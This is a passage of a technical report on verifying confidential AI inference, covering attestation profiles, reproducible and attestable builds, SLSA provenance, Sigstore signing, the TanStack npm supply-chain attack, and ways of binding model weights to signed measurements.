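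For now, the attestation report links the ID key to the launch digest. The chip signs the ID key digest and the launch digest together, and it fills in the ID key digest only after checking a signature that covers the launch digest. Both digests are in the evidence entry, where a policy engine can check them. The ID-block entry adds a convenient label, but a policy engine that read only this entry could not determine which image the developer had signed.

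Until the profile changes, a verifier that pins an AMD signer should check the ID key digest in the evidence entry itself. It should also check that the entry's type is evidence, so that the digest cannot come from another party's endorsement.

The verifier could fix this by also copying the launch digest, policy, security version number and two product labels, all of which the ID block contains. One condition could then require a given launch digest and the ID key in the same entry. A stored copy of the entry would also be less dangerous, since it would match only the same image. The verifier would still need to discard it, because a later launch might have a different author key or none.

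The vendor's manifest entry already has both the launch digest and the vendor key, but it may contain too much. Under Birkholz and colleagues' rule for reference values, the verifier copies the element list of the evidence entry that matched. An AMD evidence entry contains dozens of fields, so the rule, taken literally, would put all of them under the vendor's key, even if the vendor's manifest listed only the launch digest.

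One of these fields is HOST_DATA, which the hypervisor supplies and can use to determine which containers the VM runs. A policy engine could then find the host's chosen configuration listed under the vendor's key, although the vendor never approved it. Elsewhere the draft refers to copying only the matched claims, which would avoid the problem. Its worked example does not show which reading is correct, because the device in it reports only one element.

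### Intel's signer field

*Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, version 07, 28 May 2026), which covers SGX and TDX, handles signers differently. It puts the hash of an SGX enclave's signing key in a claim called tee.mrsigner, next to the enclave's measurement. The authority array of this evidence entry identifies whoever signed the attestation, not the enclave's signer.

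A condition that requires the developer's key in the authority array will therefore fail on the SGX evidence, even if the developer signed the enclave. The relying party has to compare tee.mrsigner with the expected hash instead. This has an advantage over Glaze's ID-block entry because the measurement and the signer are in the same entry, so one condition can check both.

TDX has no signer check at launch, so a CoRIM manifest has to link the measurement to a signer. If a vendor signs the expected measurement of a TDX virtual machine and the evidence matches, the verifier adds a copy of the measurement with [vendor key] as its authority array. The condition {vendor key} then works for TDX as it does for AMD. In both cases, the vendor's signature covers the measurement and the verifier has checked that signature itself.

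Beaney and colleagues also let a reference value contain a set of digests, with a rule that the reported digest either must be in the set or must not be. A relying party could use the "must not" rule to reject stolen signing keys, which CoRIM's authority comparison cannot do.

However, the profile defines the rule for accepting members in two incompatible ways. Suppose a relying party accepts signers A, B and C, and an enclave reports B. Under the definition of the operator, the enclave passes because B is in the set. But the comparison algorithm later in the profile requires every digest in the relying party's set to appear in the evidence, so the enclave would fail for not reporting A and C.

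### What the drafts leave open

CoRIM does not specify how a verifier obtains its trust anchors. Two verifiers could follow the same procedure with the same manifests and produce different claims sets if one accepts the vendor's root key and the other does not. A separate draft on trust anchor stores defines a format for distributing these keys, but someone still has to choose which keys to trust.

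Accepting a signer does not limit what that signer can sign. Birkholz and colleagues regard an entity as authoritative for claims within its area of competence, and leave the choice of credible entities to policy. The matching procedure does not check whether a claim falls within the signer's area of competence. A network-card maker whose root key the verifier accepts could therefore sign a reference value for the hospital's server image and get an entry under its own key. The hospital is safe only if its policy requires the vendor's key instead of allowing any accepted signer.

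A manifest can also arrive unsigned over a secure channel. The verifier then takes the authority from the sender's login credential or certificate. If the verifier cannot establish the manifest's origin, its policy may let it record its own key, but then the authority array does not identify who made the claim.

The draft still contains a note to check where authority comparisons apply for each kind of statement, and its pseudocode handles the required keys inconsistently. The file format lets someone writing a conditional endorsement list these keys in a field called authorized-by. But when the pseudocode converts an ordinary conditional endorsement for the verifier, it copies only the environment and the claims, and drops the keys. It keeps the required keys for statements about device keys and for a series of alternative endorsements.

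A program that followed this pseudocode literally would accept machines it should reject. An endorsement meant for VMs with a security version number of at least 5 under the developer's ID key would apply to any VM with a number that high, including one running the cloud company's altered image. For the same reason, the hospital cannot safely put its two-key test in an ordinary conditional endorsement. The hospital should run the test in the policy engine, after the verifier has finished the claims set.

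The rules let an endorsement's conditions match evidence, reference-value and endorsement entries, but another unresolved comment, in the worked example, suggests that including reference values is a mistake. If the working group removed reference values from the permitted types, an endorsement in the three-entry example could no longer require the ID key or the vendor key as an authority, because only the reference-value entries have those keys in their authority arrays. It could still require the ID key digest as a claim in the evidence entry.

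The draft is also inconsistent about the authority for device keys that the verifier has checked. The file format description gives them the joint authority of the endorser and the verifier, but the pseudocode records only the verifier's key. A condition that names the endorser would therefore fail under the pseudocode, even though the description allows it to succeed.

CoRIM is nevertheless well along in the IETF's process. According to the revision history of Birkholz and colleagues' draft, the working group began its last call for comments on 27 October 2025. An early applications review found only minor problems, and an operations review in January 2026 found issues to resolve. The IETF assigned a security review in November 2025, but the history shows none completed through March 2026.

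The same history contains an August 2025 assessment of draft 08 by Michael Richardson, whom the working group's chair had appointed to guide the document through the process. Richardson judged the draft necessary and well designed, but "quite complex/tedious". Implementations existed, including the Veraison verifier, but nearly all of their developers had also helped write the draft. Richardson thought another implementation would help. A programmer who had not worked on the draft might well have to ask which keys to compare and which fields to copy.

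The AMD and Intel profiles have less standing because both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which do not represent the agreement of an IETF working group. The AMD working copy was set to expire on 17 January 2026, and version 07 of the Intel profile on 29 November 2026. A company that builds a verifier on either profile should record which version it used, because a later change to an element number or a key's encoding could stop existing conditions from matching.

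## From source code to a signed measurement

An ID block or a manifest does not show that its signer examined the code behind the measurement. A careful signer first establishes that the binary came from source code people can inspect, then calculates the measurement from that binary.

A compiled program may differ from its source code, so reviewing the source is not enough. In 2020, attackers broke into a build server at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and added code to its updates. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the source repository never changed, so only a forensic examination of the build machines exposed the attack.

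### Matching a binary to its source

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions produce exactly the same bytes on any machine. Anyone with the source can then repeat the build and compare hashes. Without this check, users have to trust the builder's account of what a binary contains. Lebon (2026), in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, notes that a builder could publish a harmless-looking list of an image's components while adding malware to the image.

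Identical bytes are hard to achieve. Compilers insert timestamps and file paths, and archive tools may store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Every dependency has to be reproducible too. Some build steps cannot be reproduced, such as signing a boot loader with an algorithm that needs a fresh random number. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Debian operating system took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Its share of unreproducible packages fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 release. *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!* (Cascadian and Lamb, 2025) puts the wider effort at about 300 contributors and 40 projects.

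After compiling a program for a confidential machine, the builder usually puts it in a container image and then packages that as an enclave or VM image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that all of these steps must be reproducible. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes confidential VM images made with mkosi, a tool that gives identical output for identical inputs and lists every Debian package in the result. Users can choose how thoroughly to check an image.

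Reproducibility protects the hospital only if someone independent repeats the build. Doing so requires access to the source code, which a developer with a proprietary model server may refuse to give.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest binary analysis for builds that are not reproducible. An auditor can compile the source and use a tool such as BinDiff to compare the result with the published binary, function by function. The auditor must then decide whether each difference is a harmless effect of the compiler or a deliberate change. A backdoor may need only a few altered instructions, so this comparison gives weaker assurance than a matching hash.

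### Building inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build itself in a TEE, which they call an attestable build. The hardware then signs a statement of which source went in and which file came out:

1. The build service starts a fresh enclave from a public image. The image contains the compilers and a small supervising program, the Enclave Client.
2. The Enclave Client opens a sandbox, and a program in the sandbox downloads the project's source and build instructions.
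3. The sandbox hashes the download and reports the hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts only one such report, before any of the project's code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which reports the hash of the finished file.
5. The hardware signs an attestation containing the enclave image's measurement, the source hash and the file hash.
6. The service publishes the attestation in a transparency log and destroys the enclave.

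The sandbox is needed because a build runs whatever scripts the project contains. The TEE protects the Enclave Client from the cloud company, but without the sandbox a malicious script could change the recorded source hash. The output hash needs less protection because users compare it with the file they receive. A script can still produce a malicious file, but the script is part of the source that the attestation identifies.

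The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and tested it on eleven programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. Building all of them took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox outside an enclave. It took 1 hour 34 minutes (14 percent longer) inside one, and 2 hours 14 minutes (62 percent longer) with a hardened sandbox. Starting each enclave added another 42 seconds on average. Clang's build time rose from 54 minutes to 63, or to 79 with the hardened sandbox. Some small builds were faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps its files in memory.

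This overhead is small compared with the work of making a large project reproducible, but users have to trust the maker of the TEE. They also have to trust the enclave image, so Hugenroth and colleagues recommend building the first image reproducibly. The two methods can also be combined. If enclaves on chips from three vendors run the same reproducible build and get the same hash, the result is sound as long as at least one vendor's TEE is sound.

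Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a build system for AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX whose own VM image is reproducible. Anyone can rebuild the image and calculate its launch measurement before trusting a build made with it. Kettle writes a record of the build and places the record's hash in the attestation report, together with a random number from whoever requested the build:

report data = SHA-256(build record) || random number

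The chip's signature on the report therefore also covers the build record, and there is no separate signing key to steal. However, Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox, so a malicious build script runs in the same VM as the program that records the build and might be able to tamper with it.

Attestable builds can also help when the source is secret. In the design in *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder runs in a TEE and publishes three values:

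d = (H(source), H(build configuration), measurement of the binary)

The attestation report contains the hash of d. An auditor who has read the source could publish its hash, and the hospital could then match that hash to the measurement of the running server without seeing the source or the binary. The third value is a measurement rather than an ordinary file hash, so the hospital can compare it directly with the server's attestation report. The builder must be open source and reproducible, or its binaries must be public.

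Researchers are also working on ways to avoid trusting the hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores mathematical proofs that a specific compiler produced a given binary from given source code. Others could check such a proof without repeating the compilation.

### What a provenance statement contains

A provenance statement records how software was built in a form that programs can check. The most common format combines two specifications, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). In-toto defines the statement, which names files and contains a claim about them, called the predicate. SLSA defines the predicate for builds. A signed envelope wraps the statement.

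The fields in version 1 of SLSA's provenance format, with the in-toto fields first, are:

| Field | Contents | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Names and hashes of the finished files | Must match the file in hand |
| predicateType | The kind of claim, here SLSA provenance | Determines how to read the rest |
| buildType | The template that the build followed | Gives the parameters their meaning |
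| externalParameters | Inputs that a user of the build platform controls, such as the repository and branch | Must match expectations, with no unexpected entries |
| internalParameters | Settings that the platform chose | Helps with debugging; needs no check |
| resolvedDependencies | Files the build fetched, such as the exact source commit | Helps trace a bad component, but may be incomplete |
| builder.id | The build platform, including everyone trusted to run it | Must be an accepted platform for this signer |
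| builder.version and builderDependencies | Versions and components of the platform | Helps with investigations |
| metadata | The run's identifier, start time and end time | Helps find the run's logs |
| byproducts | Other files from the build, such as logs | Helps with investigations |

The verifier has to check the signer and the builder as a pair. GitHub can sign statements about builds on GitHub Actions, its service for running automated workflows, but the verifier should reject a statement signed by GitHub about a Google Cloud build. Otherwise the owner of one accepted key could issue statements in the name of any build platform.

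The SLSA specification also grades build platforms. Level 1 requires a provenance statement. Level 2 requires a hosted platform that authenticates the statement. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing secrets.

Ordinary provenance is not enough for confidential computing, because its subject hash normally identifies a file, whereas an attestation report contains a measurement of memory. The publisher therefore needs another statement that gives the measurement the file should produce. In-toto allows this because its statements can contain any type of predicate.

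### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Someone still has to sign these statements, and a build server is a bad place to store a valuable key. Sigstore, a free signing service managed by the Linux Foundation, lets a workflow sign with a key that exists only briefly.

A workflow running on GitHub Actions can request an identity token, which is a short-lived message, signed by GitHub, that names the repository, workflow file and branch. The signing program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the workflow. The program signs the file, records the signature in Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, and discards the private key.

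A user who checks the signature a month later will find that the certificate has expired, but the log's timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The signature, certificate and proof of logging go into one file called a bundle, a format that GitHub's attestation tool also produces.

A transparency log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, which lets its operator prove that the log contains a particular entry and that the current version extends an earlier one without deleting or changing anything. The operator could still show different versions to different people, so independent witnesses need to compare what they see.

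The user also has to specify whose signature is acceptable, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a Fulcio certificate. Sigstore's documentation gives a command that names the exact workflow file, the branch, and the service that issued the token. An older example from Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential machines, checks the repository and workflow file but accepts any branch. Someone with permission to create a branch and run the workflow there could therefore pass the check with a modified copy.

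A verifier compares the keys in its authority array byte for byte, which works poorly for workflow identities because each signature uses a new key. A condition written for one release would fail on the next. The verifier could instead check the bundle and then record the measurement under its own stable key.

### Tinfoil's release workflow

Tinfoil's current releases show how these parts fit together. Each one starts with a configuration file, tinfoil-config.yml, which gives the hashes of the firmware and VM image, a cryptographic commitment to the model weights, the containers to run, and the machine's resources. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the release then goes through the following steps:

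1. Tinfoil commits the configuration file to a public GitHub repository and tags a new release.
2. The tag starts a GitHub Actions workflow called measure-image-action.
3. The workflow assembles the image and predicts the measurements that the processor should report when it starts.
4. The workflow puts the predicted measurements in a signed statement, using a Sigstore certificate issued to the workflow itself.
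5. The signature goes into Sigstore's log, and the bundle appears on the repository's release page.

The hash of the Tinfoil VM's configuration file is part of the Linux kernel's command line, which the processor measures. At startup, the VM compares the file with the measured hash. Replacing one container therefore changes the expected measurement, whereas Contrast on AMD machines needs a separate check of HOST_DATA.

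Tinfoil acknowledges that the log proves which binary the workflow built but not that the binary matches the published source, so it also makes the VM image reproducible. Because rebuilding the image for every connection would be too slow, Tinfoil's client software compares the running machine's measurement with the logged one. Auditors can rebuild the image to check the log.

Tinfoil can still release malicious code, because it controls the repository and the workflow will sign whatever release the company tags. But the release leaves a public record, so Tinfoil could not secretly give the hospital a special version as long as the hospital's software accepts only logged measurements and somebody examines the log.

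### What a thief gains from each kind of signer

The choice of signer determines what an attacker has to steal and how long the theft remains useful.

| Signer | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a key file | A copy of the file and any password | Sign anything, anywhere, until relying parties reject the key | None, unless verifiers require a log entry |
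| A company key in secure hardware | Access to the company's signing service | Sign whatever the service allows, for as long as the access lasts | The company's own records |
| A workflow identity | A way to change the workflow or run code inside it | Get valid signatures during affected runs | A public log entry for each signature |

A person can refuse to sign something suspicious, which an automated workflow will not do. But that person may be tricked, bribed or forced by a court into signing, and anyone who steals the key file can sign with it on their own computer.

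A company key usually covers more products and customers. *gce-tcb-verifier* (deeglaze) describes tools for signing the expected measurements of Google's VM firmware for SEV-SNP and TDX, and for managing the signing keys. An attacker who copied such a key could approve altered firmware for every relying party that pins the key. If the key is kept in hardware that never releases it, the attacker can only request signatures during the break-in, although one signature on a malicious measurement may be enough.

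A workflow identity has no long-lived private key to copy. The relying party must trust everyone who can change the repository, GitHub to issue correct identity tokens, and Sigstore to issue correct certificates. An attacker who controlled Fulcio or GitHub's token service could impersonate any workflow, though verifiers would still require a log entry.

### Valid signatures on malicious packages

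On 11 May 2026, attackers exploited this dependence by publishing 84 malicious package files under 42 names belonging to TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript tools on the npm package registry. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that developers downloaded the affected packages millions of times a week. The malware stole credentials from build systems to spread, and reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

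According to SLSA (2026), which publishes the specification, a badly configured workflow ran an outsider's code with the project's privileges. That code left altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow loaded them, the attackers' code took that workflow's identity token from memory, obtained a valid certificate and published the packages without needing to forge a signature.

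The provenance statements correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A user who checked all three would have accepted the malicious packages, because the real workflow had produced them. The statements contained no evidence that an attacker's code was running inside the workflow.

Kurmi and others reported that the packages had valid provenance at SLSA level 3, but the SLSA project disputes the level. The statements were cryptographically valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and the build platform did not isolate the cache and the signing identity as level 3 requires. A platform that met those requirements would have blocked the attack's route through the cache, but it would not have fixed the misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in.

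A reproducible build would also have helped, since a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages. An attestable build would have helped only if it controlled all its inputs. The prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues starts each build in a fresh enclave but still gives it internet access, so a workflow that downloaded a poisoned cache could produce a malicious file with a genuine hardware attestation. Arko and Asad require a fixed hash for every dependency, which would catch a substituted package, but they leave blocking network access at the kernel level to future work.

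Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test detected a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Ordinary tools for checking provenance do not look at whether the run succeeded.

A worm called ChainDrop did something similar in August 2026. Harness, which sells build tools, reports that some of the worm's malicious packages went out through legitimate GitHub workflows and kept valid provenance. In these cases the malicious source or workflow input entered before the build began, so even a perfectly isolated build would have produced an accurate record of a malicious package.

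A similar attack on the workflow of the hospital's AI developer could produce a malicious server image, an expected measurement that matches it and a valid signature on that measurement. Every check from the processor to the signer would then succeed. An independent review or rebuild before the hospital accepts a release would offer some protection, as would waiting long enough for others to notice the attack.

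### Rotation and revocation

A developer who replaces a long-lived key has to get the new public key to relying parties before the old one stops working. Keyless signing removes this task, but relying parties still have to update their policies if the developer moves its project to another repository or renames the workflow file, because either change alters the identity in the certificate.

Rejecting every signature made with a stolen key when it is revoked could shut down safe machines, because the key's owner may have used it for years of legitimate releases. A proposal on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) attaches to each revocation the time of the last signature known to precede the theft. Earlier signatures stay valid, with a warning to the user, but the owner must re-sign any later legitimate releases with a new key. An independent service must timestamp the signatures, since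 a thief could otherwise backdate new ones.

After an attack like the one on TanStack, revoking the signer would do little good because the workflow's identity still belongs to the right project and most of its releases are genuine. Relying parties instead need to reject the files from the compromised runs. Provenance helps because it lists the run and at least some of the dependencies. For attestable builds, the developer can use the same records to find everything built with a bad compiler or on processor firmware with a known flaw, then revoke and rebuild it.

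### Preventing rollback

SGX enclaves and AMD ID blocks have security version numbers so that verifiers can reject old releases with known flaws. Arko and Asad apply the same idea to the build system. A verifier keeps a list of acceptable Kettle measurements and can require a minimum Kettle version to reject builds made with older, flawed versions.

CoRIM offers two other controls. A manifest can have a validity period, after which the verifier discards it. A separate signed list can name the sets of reference values and endorsements that are currently active, and a verifier can be set to ignore everything else. The publisher can then retire a release by issuing a new list, without waiting for the old manifest to expire. Short validity periods limit how long an attacker can use an old manifest or list, but healthy machines will fail attestation if the publisher doesn't renew the current ones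 in time.

Tinfoil is testing a related system in beta. Its verifier accepts a release only if it has a signed confirmation, called a freshness witness, that is by default at most seven days old. Once Tinfoil stops confirming a flawed release, clients should reject it within about a week. Several releases may have current witnesses at the same time, so the rule does not force clients onto the newest one. A customer can also pin a particular version or hash.

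An operator sometimes has a good reason to return to an older version, for example when an update breaks the service. A system that permits only higher version numbers would block this. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents REBOUND, a framework that lets a written policy authorize particular rollbacks and records each one in a tamper-evident log. Anyone who can authorize a rollback then becomes another target for attackers, because a rollback can bring back old flaws.

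### Who watches the log

A log entry prevents nothing by itself. The developer is in the best position to notice a stolen identity, because only the developer knows which releases it meant to make. A developer's monitoring system could compare each new log entry with its planned releases and raise an alarm if any do not match.

The developer will not report its own misconduct, however, so customers or auditors also need to watch. They can look for measurements that match no published source, and rebuild some of the releases that do. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but does stop an operator from hiding a malicious build afterwards. It suggests that a vendor could pay for one audit that all its customers rely on. That seems more realistic than expecting each hospital to employ people who can read an AI server's source code.

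### The strength of the signature algorithms

All of these signatures are secure only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a breakthrough in attacking the algorithms among the risks to confidential inference. SGX enclave signatures use RSA with 3,072-bit keys, while AMD's ID blocks use ECDSA. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, and standards bodies have long advised against 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 3,072 bits are far harder to break this way, and factoring does not threaten ECDSA.

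A large quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST therefore published ML-DSA, a replacement signature standard based on lattices. US agencies advise organizations to plan the switch early. A developer that signs its own manifests can change algorithms as soon as its customers' verifiers support the new one, but a developer that relies on ID blocks has to wait for AMD to support one.

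## Bringing the model weights under the same chain

The launch digest covers the software in a confidential VM at startup. A model server normally reads its weights from disk later, so the processor never measures them. The hospital could check every hash and key described so far and still get answers from the wrong model.

This can happen without an outside attacker. Tinfoil (2026) notes that people often report different results from the same model at different providers, and that a provider could silently serve a compressed version. A dishonest cloud company could also swap the files on a disk it controls.

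Putting the weights in the VM image would bring them under the launch digest, but every model would then need its own image, even though most of the contents would be the same. The alternative is to measure a small program that checks the weights when they arrive. That program needs a way to identify the expected weights, and the hospital needs to know who published them.

### Signing the model files

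A downloaded model is a folder containing the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes how to cover the whole folder with one signature. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files don't change.

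CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes how a verifier checks the result:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest and decides whether it accepts the signer.
2. It hashes the model files on its own disk.
3. It compares each hash with the manifest and rejects the model if any of them differ.

Some folders contain the same model in several formats, and a user can check just the files they need. The signer can hash portions of very large files separately, which lets several processors share the work.

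Publishers can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key pair or a short-lived Sigstore certificate. IBM's verification command for its Granite models specifies the signer's IBM email address and the IBM login service that must confirm it.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity.

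NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and the Kaggle prototype signs them during upload. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it recommends signing at both points. It also cautions that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

Tinfoil points out that on a confidential machine, a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the software has verified the signature. The hospital also has no evidence that the check ran unless the checking program is part of the measured software.

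### From the weights to the launch digest

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap makes the launch digest depend on the weights without loading them first. The process has six steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compares the files with the site's checksums.
2. It packs them into a read-only disk image with the same layout every time.
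3. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that ends in a single 32-byte root hash.
4. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the release's configuration file, whose own hash is on the measured kernel command line.
5. Once the VM has checked the configuration file at startup, it attaches the disk image, using the root hash from the file.
6. Whenever the model server reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks the block against the root hash. If the check fails, the server gets an error instead of the data.

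Tinfoil's documentation describes this route through the configuration file, while its article on Modelwrap describes putting the root hash directly on the command line. Either way, changing one bit of the weights changes the expected launch digest, so a signature on that digest also covers the weights.

A tree with only four blocks, B0 to B3, looks like this:

```
                  root = H(h01 || h23)
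                 /                    \
      h01 = H(h0 || h1)         h23 = H(h2 || h3)
        /          \              /          \
  h0 = H(B0)   h1 = H(B1)   h2 = H(B2)   h3 = H(B3)
```

Suppose the server reads B2. The kernel hashes the block to get h2 and fetches h3 and h01 from the stored tree. It combines h2 with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23 to get a root, and compares it with the root hash from the configuration file. The kernel does not have to read the other three blocks. The tree can stay on the cloud company's disk because a false hash would lead to the wrong root.

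Each branching point in a dm-verity tree joins 128 hashes instead of two, so a 140-gigabyte model, which has about 34 million blocks, needs four levels instead of 26. The lowest level adds about 1/128 of the model's size and the others add much less, which agrees with the 0.8 percent that Tinfoil measured.

The disk also contains a header describing the tree's format. Version 0.2.1 of Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) ignores this header and takes the format settings from fixed constants and attested values, so the cloud company cannot interfere with the check by editing the header.

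Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to pack a 554-gigabyte model, and it has to pack each version only once. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80 percent longer with verification. Answering requests is no slower, because by then the weights are in the GPU's memory. For the same reason, dm-verity cannot detect a change to the weights after they have loaded.

Anyone can repeat the packing of a public model and compare the root hashes. If the model is private, the hospital can tell when the weights change but has to take the developer's word for what they are.

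Modelwrap's check against Hugging Face's checksums does not establish who made the model. To connect the publisher's identity to the running server, an auditor could verify an OMS signature on the original files, run Modelwrap on those same files, and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the release. A match would be evidence that the server must load the weights the publisher signed.

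### Runtime registers and encrypted weights

Another approach is to measure the weights when the server loads them. Intel TDX has runtime registers that software can add to but not overwrite. A startup program could hash the weights and extend a register:

register := Hash(register || hash of the weights)

The attestation report includes the register's value, so the verifier can learn which model the software loaded. The launch digest stays the same for every model, which suits a service that changes models often. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such register, but software in the VM can put a hash of the weights in the report's field for VM-supplied data.

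A register records which model the server loads but does not stop it from using the wrong one. The relying party has to calculate the expected value, compare it with the reported value and refuse to send data if they differ. It also has to trust the measured software to extend the register with the correct hash and to use the same copy of the weights that it hashed, because a second read from the disk could return different bytes. If the server later loads another model, the change will appear only in a new attestation report. For a hospital that uses one approved model for months, a root hash in the launch digest is simpler and safer.

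The developer encrypts the weights, mainly to guard against theft, and releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a presentation by Trzupek, an executive at the certificate company DigiCert, summarizes this approach as "Attestation gates the key, not the model" and applies it to an AI model inside an MRI scanner.

Modelwrap can also encrypt its packages. It derives a separate key for each package from a master key and an identifier that includes the package's root hash. Encrypted packages keep the hash tree because the encryption mode, AES-XTS, hides data but does not detect tampering.

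Encryption alone gives the hospital little assurance about which model is answering. A machine that can decrypt the approved model might also be able to load an unencrypted one, so the measured configuration has to prevent that.

### When the weights change

Developers rarely serve a model exactly as it came out of training. Any change to the files changes their hashes, so the old signature no longer applies, even if the model behaves almost identically. CoSAI therefore calls for a new signature on every derived model. It also recommends linking each derived model's signature to those of the models it depends on.

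| Change | Effect on the files | How an outsider could check the link to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Puts the weights in another layout, sometimes with rounding | Repeat the conversion and compare hashes |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory | Repeat it with the same inputs and software settings |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the weights through further training | Usually rely on a signed statement from whoever did it |
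| Adapter | Adds a small file of extra weights and leaves the original files alone | Check the hashes of both the original and the adapter |

Adapters are easy to miss because the original model's root hash remains correct. The measured configuration has to list every permitted adapter and stop the server from accepting others at runtime.

Small differences between computers can change the result of quantization, so it is harder to repeat than it looks. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the quantization from the record alone, partly because GGUF has no field for this information.

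Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories. Using only the published descriptions, they could not match any of the files of the common Q4_K_M type. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. The details were a compiler setting that determines whether a multiplication and an addition are rounded together or separately, and the precision chosen for individual parts of some models.

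They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the platforms they tested. It worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.06 percent. Publishers could therefore remove most of this uncertainty with almost no loss in prediction quality, but they would also have to supply the calibration data used for quantization, because recomputing it did not give a match.

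A signature on the quantized file alone does not show that the file was quantized honestly. Someone other than the original developer often quantizes the model, and that person could validly sign a backdoored file. A verifier also cannot accept a file just because its weights are close to the expected values. Liu and Tsai's statistical test missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words, so they recommend exact reproduction.

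*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links a quantized model to its parent. In version 00 of this individual internet draft, dated 31 March 2026, the record contains the hashes of both models, the parent's signature, a hash of the quantization tool, and the errors introduced in each layer. The record makes the signer accountable for the claimed parent. But Liu and Tsai note that someone on another platform can't work out how to build an equivalent tool from the tool's hash, and that a targeted edit can stay within per-layer error limits.

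A developer could instead run the quantizer in a TEE, much like an attestable build, and have the hardware sign the hashes of the input and output. This would also work for fine-tuning, which is much harder to repeat exactly. Neither method would catch a parent model designed to misbehave only after quantization, since an untampered quantizer would still produce the harmful version.

### Deviations while the server is running

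A service may run several models and use a router to choose which one answers each request. Tinfoil's router runs in its own confidential VM. A table compiled into the router's measured code specifies which repository each model's server must come from, and the router checks a server's attestation before sending it any data. The measured code therefore fixes the routing rules, but an attacker who exploited a bug in the running router might bypass them.

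Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, argue that attestation cannot reveal such an attack because its evidence is static. The attestation report covers what the machine loaded and any hashes the software added, but not whether the software then behaved correctly. An attacker could replace the weights after the measurement, or send a request to a smaller model, without changing anything the processor had measured.

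Their system, EVOLVE, produces evidence about an individual request. It has two parts: a compiler add-on that inserts checks into the program, and a monitor that carries them out. The monitor is in the VM's firmware, so the launch measurement includes it. A request proceeds as follows:

1. The client sends an input and a random number, and names the model it wants.
2. The monitor stores the input and authorizes only that model's code to write the output. Library code that several models share counts as part of the chosen model until the request is finished.
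3. While the model runs, the monitor checks almost every write to memory, and every function call whose destination the program chooses as it runs.
4. The monitor records a violation if other code tries to write the output, or if any code tries to alter the input or the monitor's records. It does the same for a call into another model's code.
5. The monitor puts the input, the output, the client's random number and four flags in the attestation report. The flags record that the model started, that it finished, that there were no forbidden writes, and that there were no forbidden calls.

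The client accepts the answer only if all four flags equal 1. Ordinary attestation would still be needed to show that the monitor itself is genuine.

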